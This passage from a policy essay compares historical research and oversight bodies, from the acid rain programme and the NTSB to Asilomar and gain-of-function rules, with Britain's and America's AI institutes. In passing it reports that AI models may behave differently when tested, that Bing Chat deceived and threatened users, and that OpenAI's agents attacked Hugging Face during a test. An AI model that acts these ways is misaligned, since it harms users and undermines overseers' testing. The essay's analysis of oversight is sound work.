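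But Congress created NAPAP before Reagan took office, while President Jimmy Carter was preparing to negotiate pollution cuts with Canada. Supporters of controls later agreed to expand the research, but they set three conditions. Opponents had to explain why each gap in knowledge mattered to the decision. The scientists needed a reasonable chance of greatly reducing the uncertainty within five to ten years. And the government had to actually provide the money.

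Those conditions are sensible, and they resemble two premises of the case for an AI research body, that knowing more would change decisions and that research can supply the knowledge in time. The government also assumed that widespread damage was unlikely within the next five to ten years, which it needed to believe before waiting. Later findings mostly supported that assumption.

The conditions included no promise to act. Opponents never had to say how many acidic lakes would persuade them to accept controls, so they could ask for more research whatever the scientists found. Congress passed the law without the final assessment, which suggests that the politics had changed more than the science. Riordan observed that politicians demand more scientific certainty when the public is more divided.

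The coal states would have opposed controls in the 1980s even if nobody had funded research, so NAPAP probably did not cause the delay. But it gave people who wanted a delay a respectable argument and a ten-year timetable. An AI company that dislikes a proposed rule could use a public research body in the same way, by calling for another study each time one ends.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

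NAPAP had one subject, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress founded in 1972, had to give early warning of the good and bad effects of any technology that Congress might fund or regulate. Concern about environmental damage helped inspire the OTA, but Congress mainly wanted technical advice that did not come from the president's officials, according to Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*. Those officials were often asking Congress to pay for the projects on which they were advising it.

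The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes an office overseen by a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. Committee chairs requested most studies and could also pass on requests from their committee's senior minority member. The office could not run laboratories, and its staff, which Congress capped at 143 for the office's last decade, relied heavily on outside experts. Its reports set out options without recommending one. The board could, by majority vote, compel people to testify and hand over documents, but the office had no say over what anyone did with a technology.

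The Office of Technology Assessment's budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to about $21 million in 1995, and it produced roughly 750 assessments and shorter papers. *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, published in The Scientist, says that a report occasionally had a clear effect on Congress. The office's influence is hard to trace because it tended to list options, and a legislator who picked one might have done so anyway. Some studies took 18 months or more, and a former chairman of the House science committee complained that they often arrived well after the decision.

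OTA's two-party board did not prevent accusations of bias. In the early 1980s an OTA study cast doubt on Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's general quality control but accused it of setting out to discredit the plan. Experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the study's accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the study, and they defended it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Whether such a shield would work is largely a technical question, but people treated the answer as political because a president had staked so much on the plan.

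Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 after pledging to cut the legislature's own staff. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* attributes the end of OTA's funding in 1995 to that pledge. Ron Packard, who oversaw the relevant budget in the House, said that OTA had done a good job but that other agencies did the same work. A proposal to move a smaller version of OTA into the Congressional Research Service failed.

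Later events cast doubt on Packard's argument. The General Accounting Office, one of the agencies he had in mind, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. OTA's total of 750 includes many shorter papers, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is very large. In 2019 the agency, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, set up a new science office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140, close to the size of the OTA staff that Congress had dismissed.

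Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so the office still has legal powers and a structure, but no money. Supporters of an AI research body often want to protect it with a statute, but OTA's case suggests that a statute gives little protection against a legislature that controls the budget. OTA also depended on Congress as its only client. Few people outside Congress needed its reports badly enough to fight for it, and no law required anyone in Congress to wait for a report or respond to it.

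### Counting asteroids

Before the 1990s, astronomers knew that large asteroids had struck the Earth, but had found only a small share of those that might do so again. In 1998 NASA committed to finding, within ten years, 90% of near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's) at least a kilometre across. It reached that target around 2011. In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding 90% of the objects larger than 140 metres by 2020. An object that size could devastate a region.

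Congress was slower to provide the money. NASA's near-Earth object programme had only about $4 million in 2009 and about $40 million by 2014. The agency missed the 2020 deadline. In February 2026 its planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said it had found about 40% of some 25,000 such objects, according to The Washington Times (2026). The space journalist Leonard David reports that the chairman of a House subcommittee put the share at about 44%. NASA plans to launch a new space telescope, NEO Surveyor, in 2027. Its survey will last at least five years, so NASA will meet the target at least a decade late.

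Even so, astronomers can now say how much of the danger they have examined. Once they have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can calculate its path for decades ahead and usually rule out a collision. They can also estimate how many objects they have missed. If a new telescope picks up 100 asteroids and 44 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 44% complete, provided that the telescope isn't more likely to notice the known ones. Ordinary telescopes tend to miss dark asteroids, which complicates the estimate, so NEO Surveyor will look for their heat.

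AI researchers can't measure their progress in this way. Nobody has a list of the ways a future system could fail, or an estimate of its length, so a lab that has ruled out ten can't say whether it is 90% finished or 1%. Asteroids also don't behave differently when people test them, though AI models may, and an orbit that astronomers calculated in 2010 may still be useful in 2040.

Asteroids are also easier politically. If astronomers discover a dangerous one, no company has to withdraw a product, and no industry will lobby to delay action by calling for more study. Asteroid detection is good evidence that a government can measure a poorly known risk, but only when scientists already know what to count.

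Finding a dangerous asteroid does not stop it either. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid moon and changed its path. The Washington Times reports that no spacecraft is ready to do the same in an emergency, so if astronomers found an asteroid a few months before impact, people might only be able to evacuate.

### Investigating accidents without making the rules

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends ways to prevent future ones, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), makes the rules for aircraft. NTSB investigators start without knowing the cause of a crash, but they usually have wreckage, recordings and witnesses.

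Congress separated crash investigation from aviation regulation in stages. From 1926, the Commerce Department both supervised civil aviation and investigated crashes, so it sometimes had to judge its own work. The NTSB took over investigations in 1967, but both it and the FAA belonged to the Department of Transportation. The board often had to investigate the FAA, according to the reference article *National Transportation Safety Board*. In 1974 Congress made the board a separate agency. NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes the reasoning that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency.

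Separating investigation from regulation makes it easier for investigators to blame the regulator. If two aircraft collided on a route that the FAA designed, FAA investigators would have to criticise their colleagues and perhaps admit that the agency had ignored a warning, while NTSB investigators would have no decision of their own agency to defend. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives airlines and pilots less reason to hide facts from investigators.

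The board spends roughly $140 million a year and has investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents since 1967. ISHN's *New NTSB video highlights transportation safety advances* reports that by its fiftieth anniversary the board had made over 14,500 recommendations, and that recipients had acted favourably on more than 80% of them. The 80% figure comes from the board's own publicity and counts a small change to a manual the same as an expensive redesign, but NAPAP and OTA could not have claimed a similar rate.

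One reason is that federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, to respond in writing within 90 days when the board sends a recommendation. The Secretary may accept all or part of it or refuse, but must give reasons for refusing, and the response is public. The FAA sometimes has good grounds to refuse because, unlike the board, it has to consider what a change would cost.

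NTSB recommendations also carry weight partly because a regulator, the FAA, can turn them into rules that every airline must follow. Without the FAA, the board would depend on each airline agreeing to adopt them. The board's record is therefore evidence for separating an investigator from a regulator, but much weaker evidence that an investigator can be effective without a regulator.

The board also usually starts work after people have died. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the board adopted its final report, with 50 recommendations, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB*. Before the crash, FAA records showed more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near Reagan National Airport, but nobody had acted on this warning.

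Aviation can learn from accidents because a crash kills hundreds of people at most and the next aircraft can be made safer. An epidemic that began with help from AI, or a permanent loss of control, might leave no chance to apply the lessons. Investigators can still learn from smaller failures, which is the idea behind a proposed American board for AI incidents. Unlike METR after the Hugging Face attack, the NTSB does not have to work on a company's terms, because it can issue subpoenas.

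### A decision, a date and a duty to respond

Research on the ozone layer is a useful comparison with acid rain research because American officials, including those at the EPA, dealt with both problems in the same years. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Congress paid for research, as it later did for acid rain. In 1977 it also passed a law requiring the head of the EPA to regulate any substance that could "reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health.

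Pielke and Betsill describe how that trigger worked:

1. In October 1980, at the end of Carter's presidency, the EPA acknowledged that CFCs were dangerous and called for a freeze on production.
2. Reagan's officials did not want to go ahead. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences study suggested that the threat was somewhat smaller than people had thought, and some members of Congress tried to remove the duty to regulate. They failed.
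3. In 1984 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the EPA for not acting. The agency could have withdrawn its 1980 notice, but a court could then have asked it for evidence that CFCs would not endanger the public, and it had none.
4. The EPA settled in 1985. It agreed to do more research and to support international negotiations, which led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty restricting CFCs.

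The science was still incomplete in late 1987, when the EPA assumed, for the purpose of its rules, that CFCs had not caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. Under the 1977 law, uncertainty made it harder for officials to stop addressing the issue, whereas in the acid rain dispute it had helped them put off a decision.

The trigger only partly explains the success in regulating CFCs. Pielke and Betsill acknowledge that only a few large companies made CFCs and that effective substitutes became available. Controls on acid rain threatened coal mines and power stations across several states, so a similar law might have failed in that case.

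| Research | Decision waiting for it | Date | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain | Whether to cut emissions, though Congress decided without the final assessment | 1985 for the first assessment, which came out in 1987 | None |
| OTA studies | Whatever the committee was considering | The legislative timetable, which some studies missed | None |
| Asteroid search | Whether to deflect an object or evacuate people | 2008, then 2020, both missed | None, but nobody gains by ignoring a discovery |
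| NTSB investigations | Whether to adopt each recommendation | 90 days for a reply | The Secretary of Transportation must answer |
| Ozone | Whether to restrict CFCs | None | The EPA had to regulate if it found a danger |

Deadlines seem to have mattered least. NAPAP missed its timetable without penalty, and NASA got a deadline years before it got enough money. The 1977 ozone law set no deadline for a finding, but it gave outsiders a way to force a decision once the EPA had found a danger. Committees requested most of OTA's studies, so OTA nearly always had a decision to inform, but legislators could vote before a study arrived.

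A government could attach either kind of duty to research on AI. It could copy the ozone law and require a regulator to act when there is reason to expect a certain danger, but this would need a regulator. The government would again have to choose the right test years ahead if it wanted a precise trigger. With a broad trigger, judges would have to decide which dangers someone could reasonably anticipate from systems that experts disagree about.

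The duty that applies to the Secretary of Transportation is much easier to copy. A law could require a minister to answer each finding from an AI research body within 90 days, and to publish reasons for any decision not to act. The body would gain no power over companies, and the minister could still refuse to act. But a minister who wanted more research first would have to say what that research was for.

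## Precedents: bodies that joined research with promotion or regulation

The acid rain programme, the Office of Technology Assessment and the National Transportation Safety Board could give advice but had no power over the industries they studied. In contrast, the United States let the bodies that studied or funded nuclear power, genetic engineering and experiments that make viruses more dangerous also decide what people could do with them. In all three cases, officials had to start before anyone could measure the danger.

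### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and also to protect the public from them. The commission already ran the laboratories that developed reactors and studied their safety. If its regulators demanded an expensive change to a design, they could delay plants that their colleagues were trying to get built.

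According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a growing number of critics in the 1960s thought the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and reactor siting were too weak. The conflict affected research too. In 1970 and 1971, tests in Idaho on a small model of a reactor suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own experts testified that its rules on emergency cooling were not strict enough.

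The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) first tried to separate regulation from promotion internally. It gave regulation its own director in 1961 and moved the regulators to a different site in 1963, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners. In 1973 the AEC asked Congress for a legal separation, and by then supporters of nuclear power wanted one as much as critics did. Supporters stood to gain because a licence is more reassuring when it comes from an agency that doesn't also promote reactors.

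In October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that divided the AEC. From January 1975, the NRC regulated nuclear power and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) developed it, according to an official history (Wellock and Boyle 2025). ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

The law that separated nuclear regulation from promotion also gave the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission a research office, so that it would not have to rely on the promoters' laboratories for evidence. The history of the Atomic Energy Commission is therefore a good argument against asking one body to promote a technology and judge its safety, but it gives little reason to keep regulators from doing research.

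The American AI institute has a milder form of the same conflict. It tests AI models but is part of the Department of Commerce, whose main job is to help American business. Unlike the AEC, it can't license anything, so a biased judgement would mislead people but wouldn't give a product legal approval.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC also commissioned a study to calculate the probability of a nuclear disaster. Researchers could not count past cases, because no accident at an American nuclear power station had killed members of the public. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. His team used fault trees, which start from a failure such as a loss of cooling and work backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The team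 then used records of how often each part failed to calculate the odds of the original failure. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the AEC, found the plan persuasive but wondered whether they dared to attempt it yet.

The NRC inherited the project and published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In the executive summary, they compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

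Fault trees can badly underestimate risk when parts fail together. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in 10,000 times. But if both depend on one cable that fails once in 1,000 times, cooling will fail about 11 times in 10,000. An analyst who overlooked the cable would be wrong by a factor of 11, even with perfect data on the pumps. In March 1975, seven months before the final study appeared, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the fire disabled one reactor's emergency cooling.

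In 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low, but were certain that the margins of error were too narrow. Lewis repeated this on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, where he also praised the study's method.

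Error margins that are too narrow can mislead officials even if the central estimate is right. If the central estimate is one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation, a country with 100 reactors should expect one every 200 years. If that estimate could be off by a factor of 5 in either direction, the range is 40 to 1,000 years. If it could be off by a factor of 50, the range is 4 to 10,000 years, which is too wide for the central estimate to be very reassuring.

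The NRC (1979) responded with a policy statement the following January. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group that quotes the statement, the NRC withdrew its support for the executive summary and no longer regarded the overall estimate of risk as reliable. Lewis's group had said that the summary described the study poorly and that people had misused it. Critics later made a similar complaint about the acid rain programme's summary.

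The study's defenders mostly argued that it had overestimated the danger. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high, but also that its margins of error were most likely 13 times too small, which supports Lewis's main criticism. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper comparing the study with later experience, the electricity industry's research institute conceded only that Rasmussen's team had perhaps understated the margins, though not necessarily "greatly".

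Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had run for a total of roughly 500 years by then, so the study's estimate implied about a 1 in 40 chance of a meltdown over that period. One accident can't show that the estimate was wrong. But this one began with a small leak and operator errors, which Rasmussen's team had identified as more likely to cause a meltdown than the large pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. Fault trees were therefore useful for finding weaknesses, even though the overall estimate was unreliable.

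The AEC had reason to want a reassuring answer, and this may have contributed to the overconfidence. But the NRC, which had no duty to promote nuclear power, still published the final version with error margins that were too narrow. Separating the agencies did not prevent the mistake, and a further review exposed it only three years later.

A similar calculation for loss of control over AI would need even wider margins of error, because Rasmussen's team at least knew how a reactor worked and had failure records for pumps and valves.

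### Asilomar and the recombinant DNA guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what is called recombinant DNA, and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and put it into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they knew more.

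About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They still didn't know whether the danger was real, but they agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the suspected danger. Riskier experiments would require sealed equipment and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants thought a few experiments were too dangerous to attempt with the methods of the time.

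The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited several kinds of experiment. Over the next few years, scientists found that it was very hard to make the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium cause disease. In one government experiment, researchers exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions or were exempt.

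NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants. An August 2026 summary of the rules describes them as a condition of award for the institutions NIH supports (NIH, 2026). A university that breaks them can lose its funding. Each university must also register a committee to oversee the work, and must report serious accidents and violations within 30 days.

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no money from NIH. One of Berg's ten colleagues, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Companies generally said they would follow the guidelines, but NIH could not punish those that didn't. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, required everyone doing recombinant DNA research there to follow the guidelines. Congress considered several bills that would have done the same nationally but did not pass any of them.

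That gap still exists. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy on all biological hazards that would also reduce paperwork for low-risk work. It would cover privately funded experiments at a university that receives any NIH money, but not at a company that receives none. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invites suggestions on how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions that NIH doesn't fund.

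People who favour early caution cite recombinant DNA because scientists paused before anyone was hurt and lost little by doing so, while opponents of creating an agency cite it because NIH could loosen its guidelines within a few years as evidence came in. If Congress had written the strict 1976 rules into law, they might have lasted much longer. The option to repeal AI rules after a reassuring study has the same advantage as NIH's flexibility.

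Both arguments leave something out. The danger turned out to be small, so the case can't show that the guidelines would have contained a large one. The scientists who shaped the rules also wanted to do the research, and NIH was paying for it, so the arrangement had some of the AEC's conflict of interest. Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, although laboratory containment does little to prevent deliberate misuse.

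Some of the people now warning about AI are also building it, much as Berg and his colleagues were doing the work they warned about. But rules attached to grants would affect AI developers far less than they affected biologists in 1976, who depended heavily on public money. Private companies fund the most capable AI models and would lose little if a government withheld its grants.

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

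Gain-of-function research changes an organism to give it a new ability or improve an existing one. The dispute is about experiments that make a pathogen deadlier, more contagious or harder to treat. It began in 2011, when news emerged that two laboratories had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters hope such work will help prevent pandemics by identifying dangerous strains before they appear in nature. Critics fear that an accident during the research could cause a pandemic.

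| Year | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and commissioned an assessment of risks and benefits |
| 2017 | Ended the pause and adopted a framework under which health officials reviewed the riskiest proposals before funding them |
| 2024 | Announced a policy requiring special review for more kinds of experiment |
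| 2025 | Ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to revise or replace the 2024 policy |
| 2026 | Issued a new policy that bans federal funding for such research |

Estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than a million. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, put the chance of a pandemic at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 for each year that a laboratory worked on such a flu virus. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, calculated that a pandemic would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

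The company Gryphon Scientific finished the assessment that the government had commissioned in 2016. It found that only a small share of gain-of-function research could produce a virus more dangerous than those in nature. This narrowed the dispute by helping officials decide which experiments to worry about. But Gryphon could not estimate how often accidents would cause infections, because too little was known about human error in laboratories, so the likelihood of a catastrophe remained unsettled.

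Under the 2017 framework, NIH decided which of the proposals it wanted to fund should go to other health officials for review. It therefore had a reason to overlook risks in work it liked. The 2024 policy covered a broader set of experiments, but not as broad as officials had proposed a year earlier, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). They took more than 14 months. Reason (2025) reported in September 2025 that the deadline had passed and that NIH still appeared to be funding risky work on viruses.

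The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for experiments that aim to produce, or have a substantial risk of producing, any of seven results, if the result could seriously harm society. The seven include making a pathogen more contagious, helping it resist treatment and re-creating an extinct one. Researchers can still get federal funding for an experiment that has only the potential to produce such a result, but an independent body must review it first. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose existing grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

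By late 2026 the policy was only partly in operation. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, although another passage gives them until January 2027 for some of it. Neither seems to have appeared by 17 November, when the law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy without mentioning them. The suspension Trump ordered in 2025 stays in force until both exist. It covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the new rules.

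The ban has the same gap as the recombinant DNA guidelines. Institutions that receive federal money for biology must report their privately funded work of this kind every year, but the government accepts that it would need a new law to stop all such research. It strongly encourages institutions with no federal money to follow similar procedures but does not require them to.

Some politicians also want to take decisions away from the agencies that fund the research. Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills* reports that a Senate committee voted 11 to 2 in July 2025 for a bill that would create new federal oversight of this work. An earlier version, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Risky Research Review Act*, would have set up an independent agency to review proposed funding. The idea resembles the division of the AEC.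 The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* supports it because NIH would no longer have the final say over its own grants. However, an expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another oversight committee would fill.

Research on AI can also create the danger it is meant to measure, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. But AI changes much faster than these rules have. Officials must review the 2026 policy at least every four years, while AI companies release new models every few months. The policy also does not restrict most purely computational biology. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), officials will monitor AI in this field but have not banned its use in hazardous projects.

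### Did study settle the dispute over pathogens?

More study could settle some of the questions that divide the two sides. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, supports the ban and challenges defenders of the research to name one case in which making a pathogen more dangerous helped to develop a test, drug or vaccine. Historians of medicine could look for one. ASM (2026), a society of microbiologists, predicts that the breadth of the banned categories will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Researchers could at least check which projects stopped and what they were meant to achieve.

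People might disagree even with better facts. Suppose everyone accepted that a set of experiments had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an epidemic that killed 10 million people, and that the knowledge gained would save 1,000 lives a year. On average, the experiments would kill as many people as they saved. Someone who follows maximin would stop them. Someone who compares only expected deaths would have no preference, and a third person might object that most of the people at risk had never consented to the risk.

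People who disagree about the danger sometimes accept the same procedure. In 2024 Lipsitch, who wanted stricter controls, gave the new policy an A minus, though he complained that the public would learn too little about the reviews. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that scientists worried that controls would hinder useful virus research, including the biosafety specialist Gigi Gronvall, were also largely optimistic about the policy.

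The 2026 policy has lost much of that support. Lipsitch thinks officials could apply it too permissively or too restrictively, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall told reporters, in an article that Huxiu republished, that the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Both objections are partly about vague wording, which officials could correct in the guidance without first agreeing on how likely a pandemic is.

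## What the British and American AI institutes show about research without legal powers

The companies that build advanced AI hold much of the evidence about its dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that refuses to act until it has strong evidence can make that evidence harder to obtain. Developers who don't have to disclose what they know can withhold it, and officials may then treat the lack of proof as a reason to wait longer.

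One example is Bing Chat, a chatbot Microsoft announced in February 2023. It occasionally deceived or threatened its users, though it had no means of hurting them. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on the decisions that led to them. A report would have helped other researchers a great deal but would not have improved Microsoft's public image.

A company may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible fault, an opposing lawyer may later use the email against the company. A cautious engineer might mention the fault only in conversation, so even a court that demanded every document would find no record of it.

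Casper and colleagues also suspect that some people ask for more evidence in order to delay regulation, as tobacco and oil companies once did. They criticise a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, for not disclosing the business interests of five of its 17 authors. (Narayanan was an author, but not one of the five.) Undisclosed interests are a good reason to examine an argument closely, but they don't refute it. The article also called for incident reporting and a registry, but gave regulators no particular role in either. The two groups therefore want much of the same information, but Casper and colleagues are more willing to make companies provide it.

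Their claim is most convincing for knowledge about how companies train their models and what goes wrong inside them. Outsiders can investigate some other questions themselves, as Hong and colleagues did when they measured how much AI helps novices in a laboratory. Companies have also disclosed much voluntarily. For example, OpenAI let METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face, though on OpenAI's terms.

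### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring manufacturers to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. If scientists don't know whether an ingredient is harmful, the government may have good reason to delay a ban, but it also has a reason to require the label sooner, because the label would help researchers find out.

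Casper and colleagues list 15 aims for evidence-seeking policies, beginning with a national institute that studies AI risks and tests models. Most of the others would require developers to keep records, for example of each advanced model's purpose, the risks the company found and how it protects the model from theft. Developers would also have to register their most advanced models, report serious incidents and have outsiders assess the risks. The government would see the full records, and the public would see an edited version.

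Companies could still treat all this as a formality, so Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare developers' records. Suppose four developers had written procedures for shutting down their models and a fifth had none. After an accident, the fifth would struggle to persuade a judge that it had taken reasonable care.

The burden of these policies varies more than the word "process" suggests. A company that has to register a model because a threshold was badly chosen loses only a little time on paperwork. An outside assessment could delay a release, and a rule that companies must label AI-generated content changes the product itself. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to take some of the most burdensome steps, including risk assessments. A legal duty would therefore be less of an added burden for those developers than for a smaller company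 that never made the promise.

Companies may also fear that the information will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but say this would happen only because the evidence had persuaded people. They think it would be wrong to protect a democratic society from information about what it is consuming. Evidence can also mislead, so their argument would be stronger if companies could challenge the government's reading of their records.

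By Casper and colleagues' count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 policies as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, the creation of an AI institute, though the United States also had partial proposals on registering models and reporting computing power. Both countries had created a body to study the evidence but did not require companies to supply it.

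### When does collecting evidence become regulation?

A government can adopt an evidence-seeking policy without turning its research body into a regulator. Suppose Parliament required developers to report serious incidents to AISI and let courts fine those that didn't. AISI would read the reports and publish what it learned. It would still be a research body, because Parliament made the rule and the courts would enforce it. If AISI could itself decide which companies had to report and fine those that didn't, it would be a regulator of reporting, even if it had no say over what the companies built.

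The AI Incident Reporting Act, an American bill introduced by the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran, falls between these two cases. The Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough for the law to cover. Their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. In the most serious cases, the department would have to tell the leaders of Congress within 48 hours. Deciding which models the law covers would give the department a modest power to make rules, but the reporting duty would not itself allow it to keep a model off the market.

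Who receives the reports also matters, because companies may speak less freely to AISI's scientists if those scientists can punish them for what they say. A government could avoid this by giving enforcement to another agency. AISI would lose some leverage over companies but might keep more of their trust.

### AISI's money, access and influence

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power over developers. It can't demand a model, a document or an interview, so it works with whatever companies agree to provide. It reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, that would add £40 million a year.

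Some of the support for this spending comes from the industry that AISI studies. The technology trade association techUK had requested the increase and welcomes it in *Budget Bytes*. OpenAI has also asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money. Companies have a respectable reason to support these institutes, which provide them with expert testing, but they may also prefer an adviser to a regulator.

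AISI tests the most powerful models before companies release them. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by the time DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, published its accounts for 2025–26. Companies seem to find the work useful. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents describing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable at release listed several weaknesses that AISI had found.

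This cooperation benefits both sides as long as AISI mostly finds faults that a company can fix before release. It would be harder to sustain if AISI concluded that a company should not release a model at all, because the company could ignore the advice and decline to submit its next model.

AISI's access may also depend on the American government, because American companies build most of the leading models. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest models after work with their developers and the US government (WAM, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Parliament could give AISI the power to demand models, but a company could then keep a model out of Britain, and the US government could ban its export. Legal powers would therefore help AISI less than they would help an American institute.

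AISI also funds outside research. One programme, the Challenge Fund, has £5 million for grants of up to £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for at least 25 projects. The fund brings in more points of view than AISI has on its own staff, but AISI runs it, so even researchers who think the institute is studying the wrong dangers have to apply to the institute for a grant from it.

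Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has close links to the prime minister. Jade Leung, who had been its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, became its vice-chair in September 2026. She also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Transformer reports that AISI also contributes to the work of regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre, which lets it influence decisions it has no power to make.

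AISI's influence was easiest to see in late November 2026, when its directors briefed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the growing risks of AI. The government published their briefing, the de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) letter, at his request. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but remained "highly uncertain".

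Burnham quoted this conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He promised to seek an international agreement on AI in 2027, when Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies, and said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that AISI will publish details of proposed international standards for other countries to discuss.

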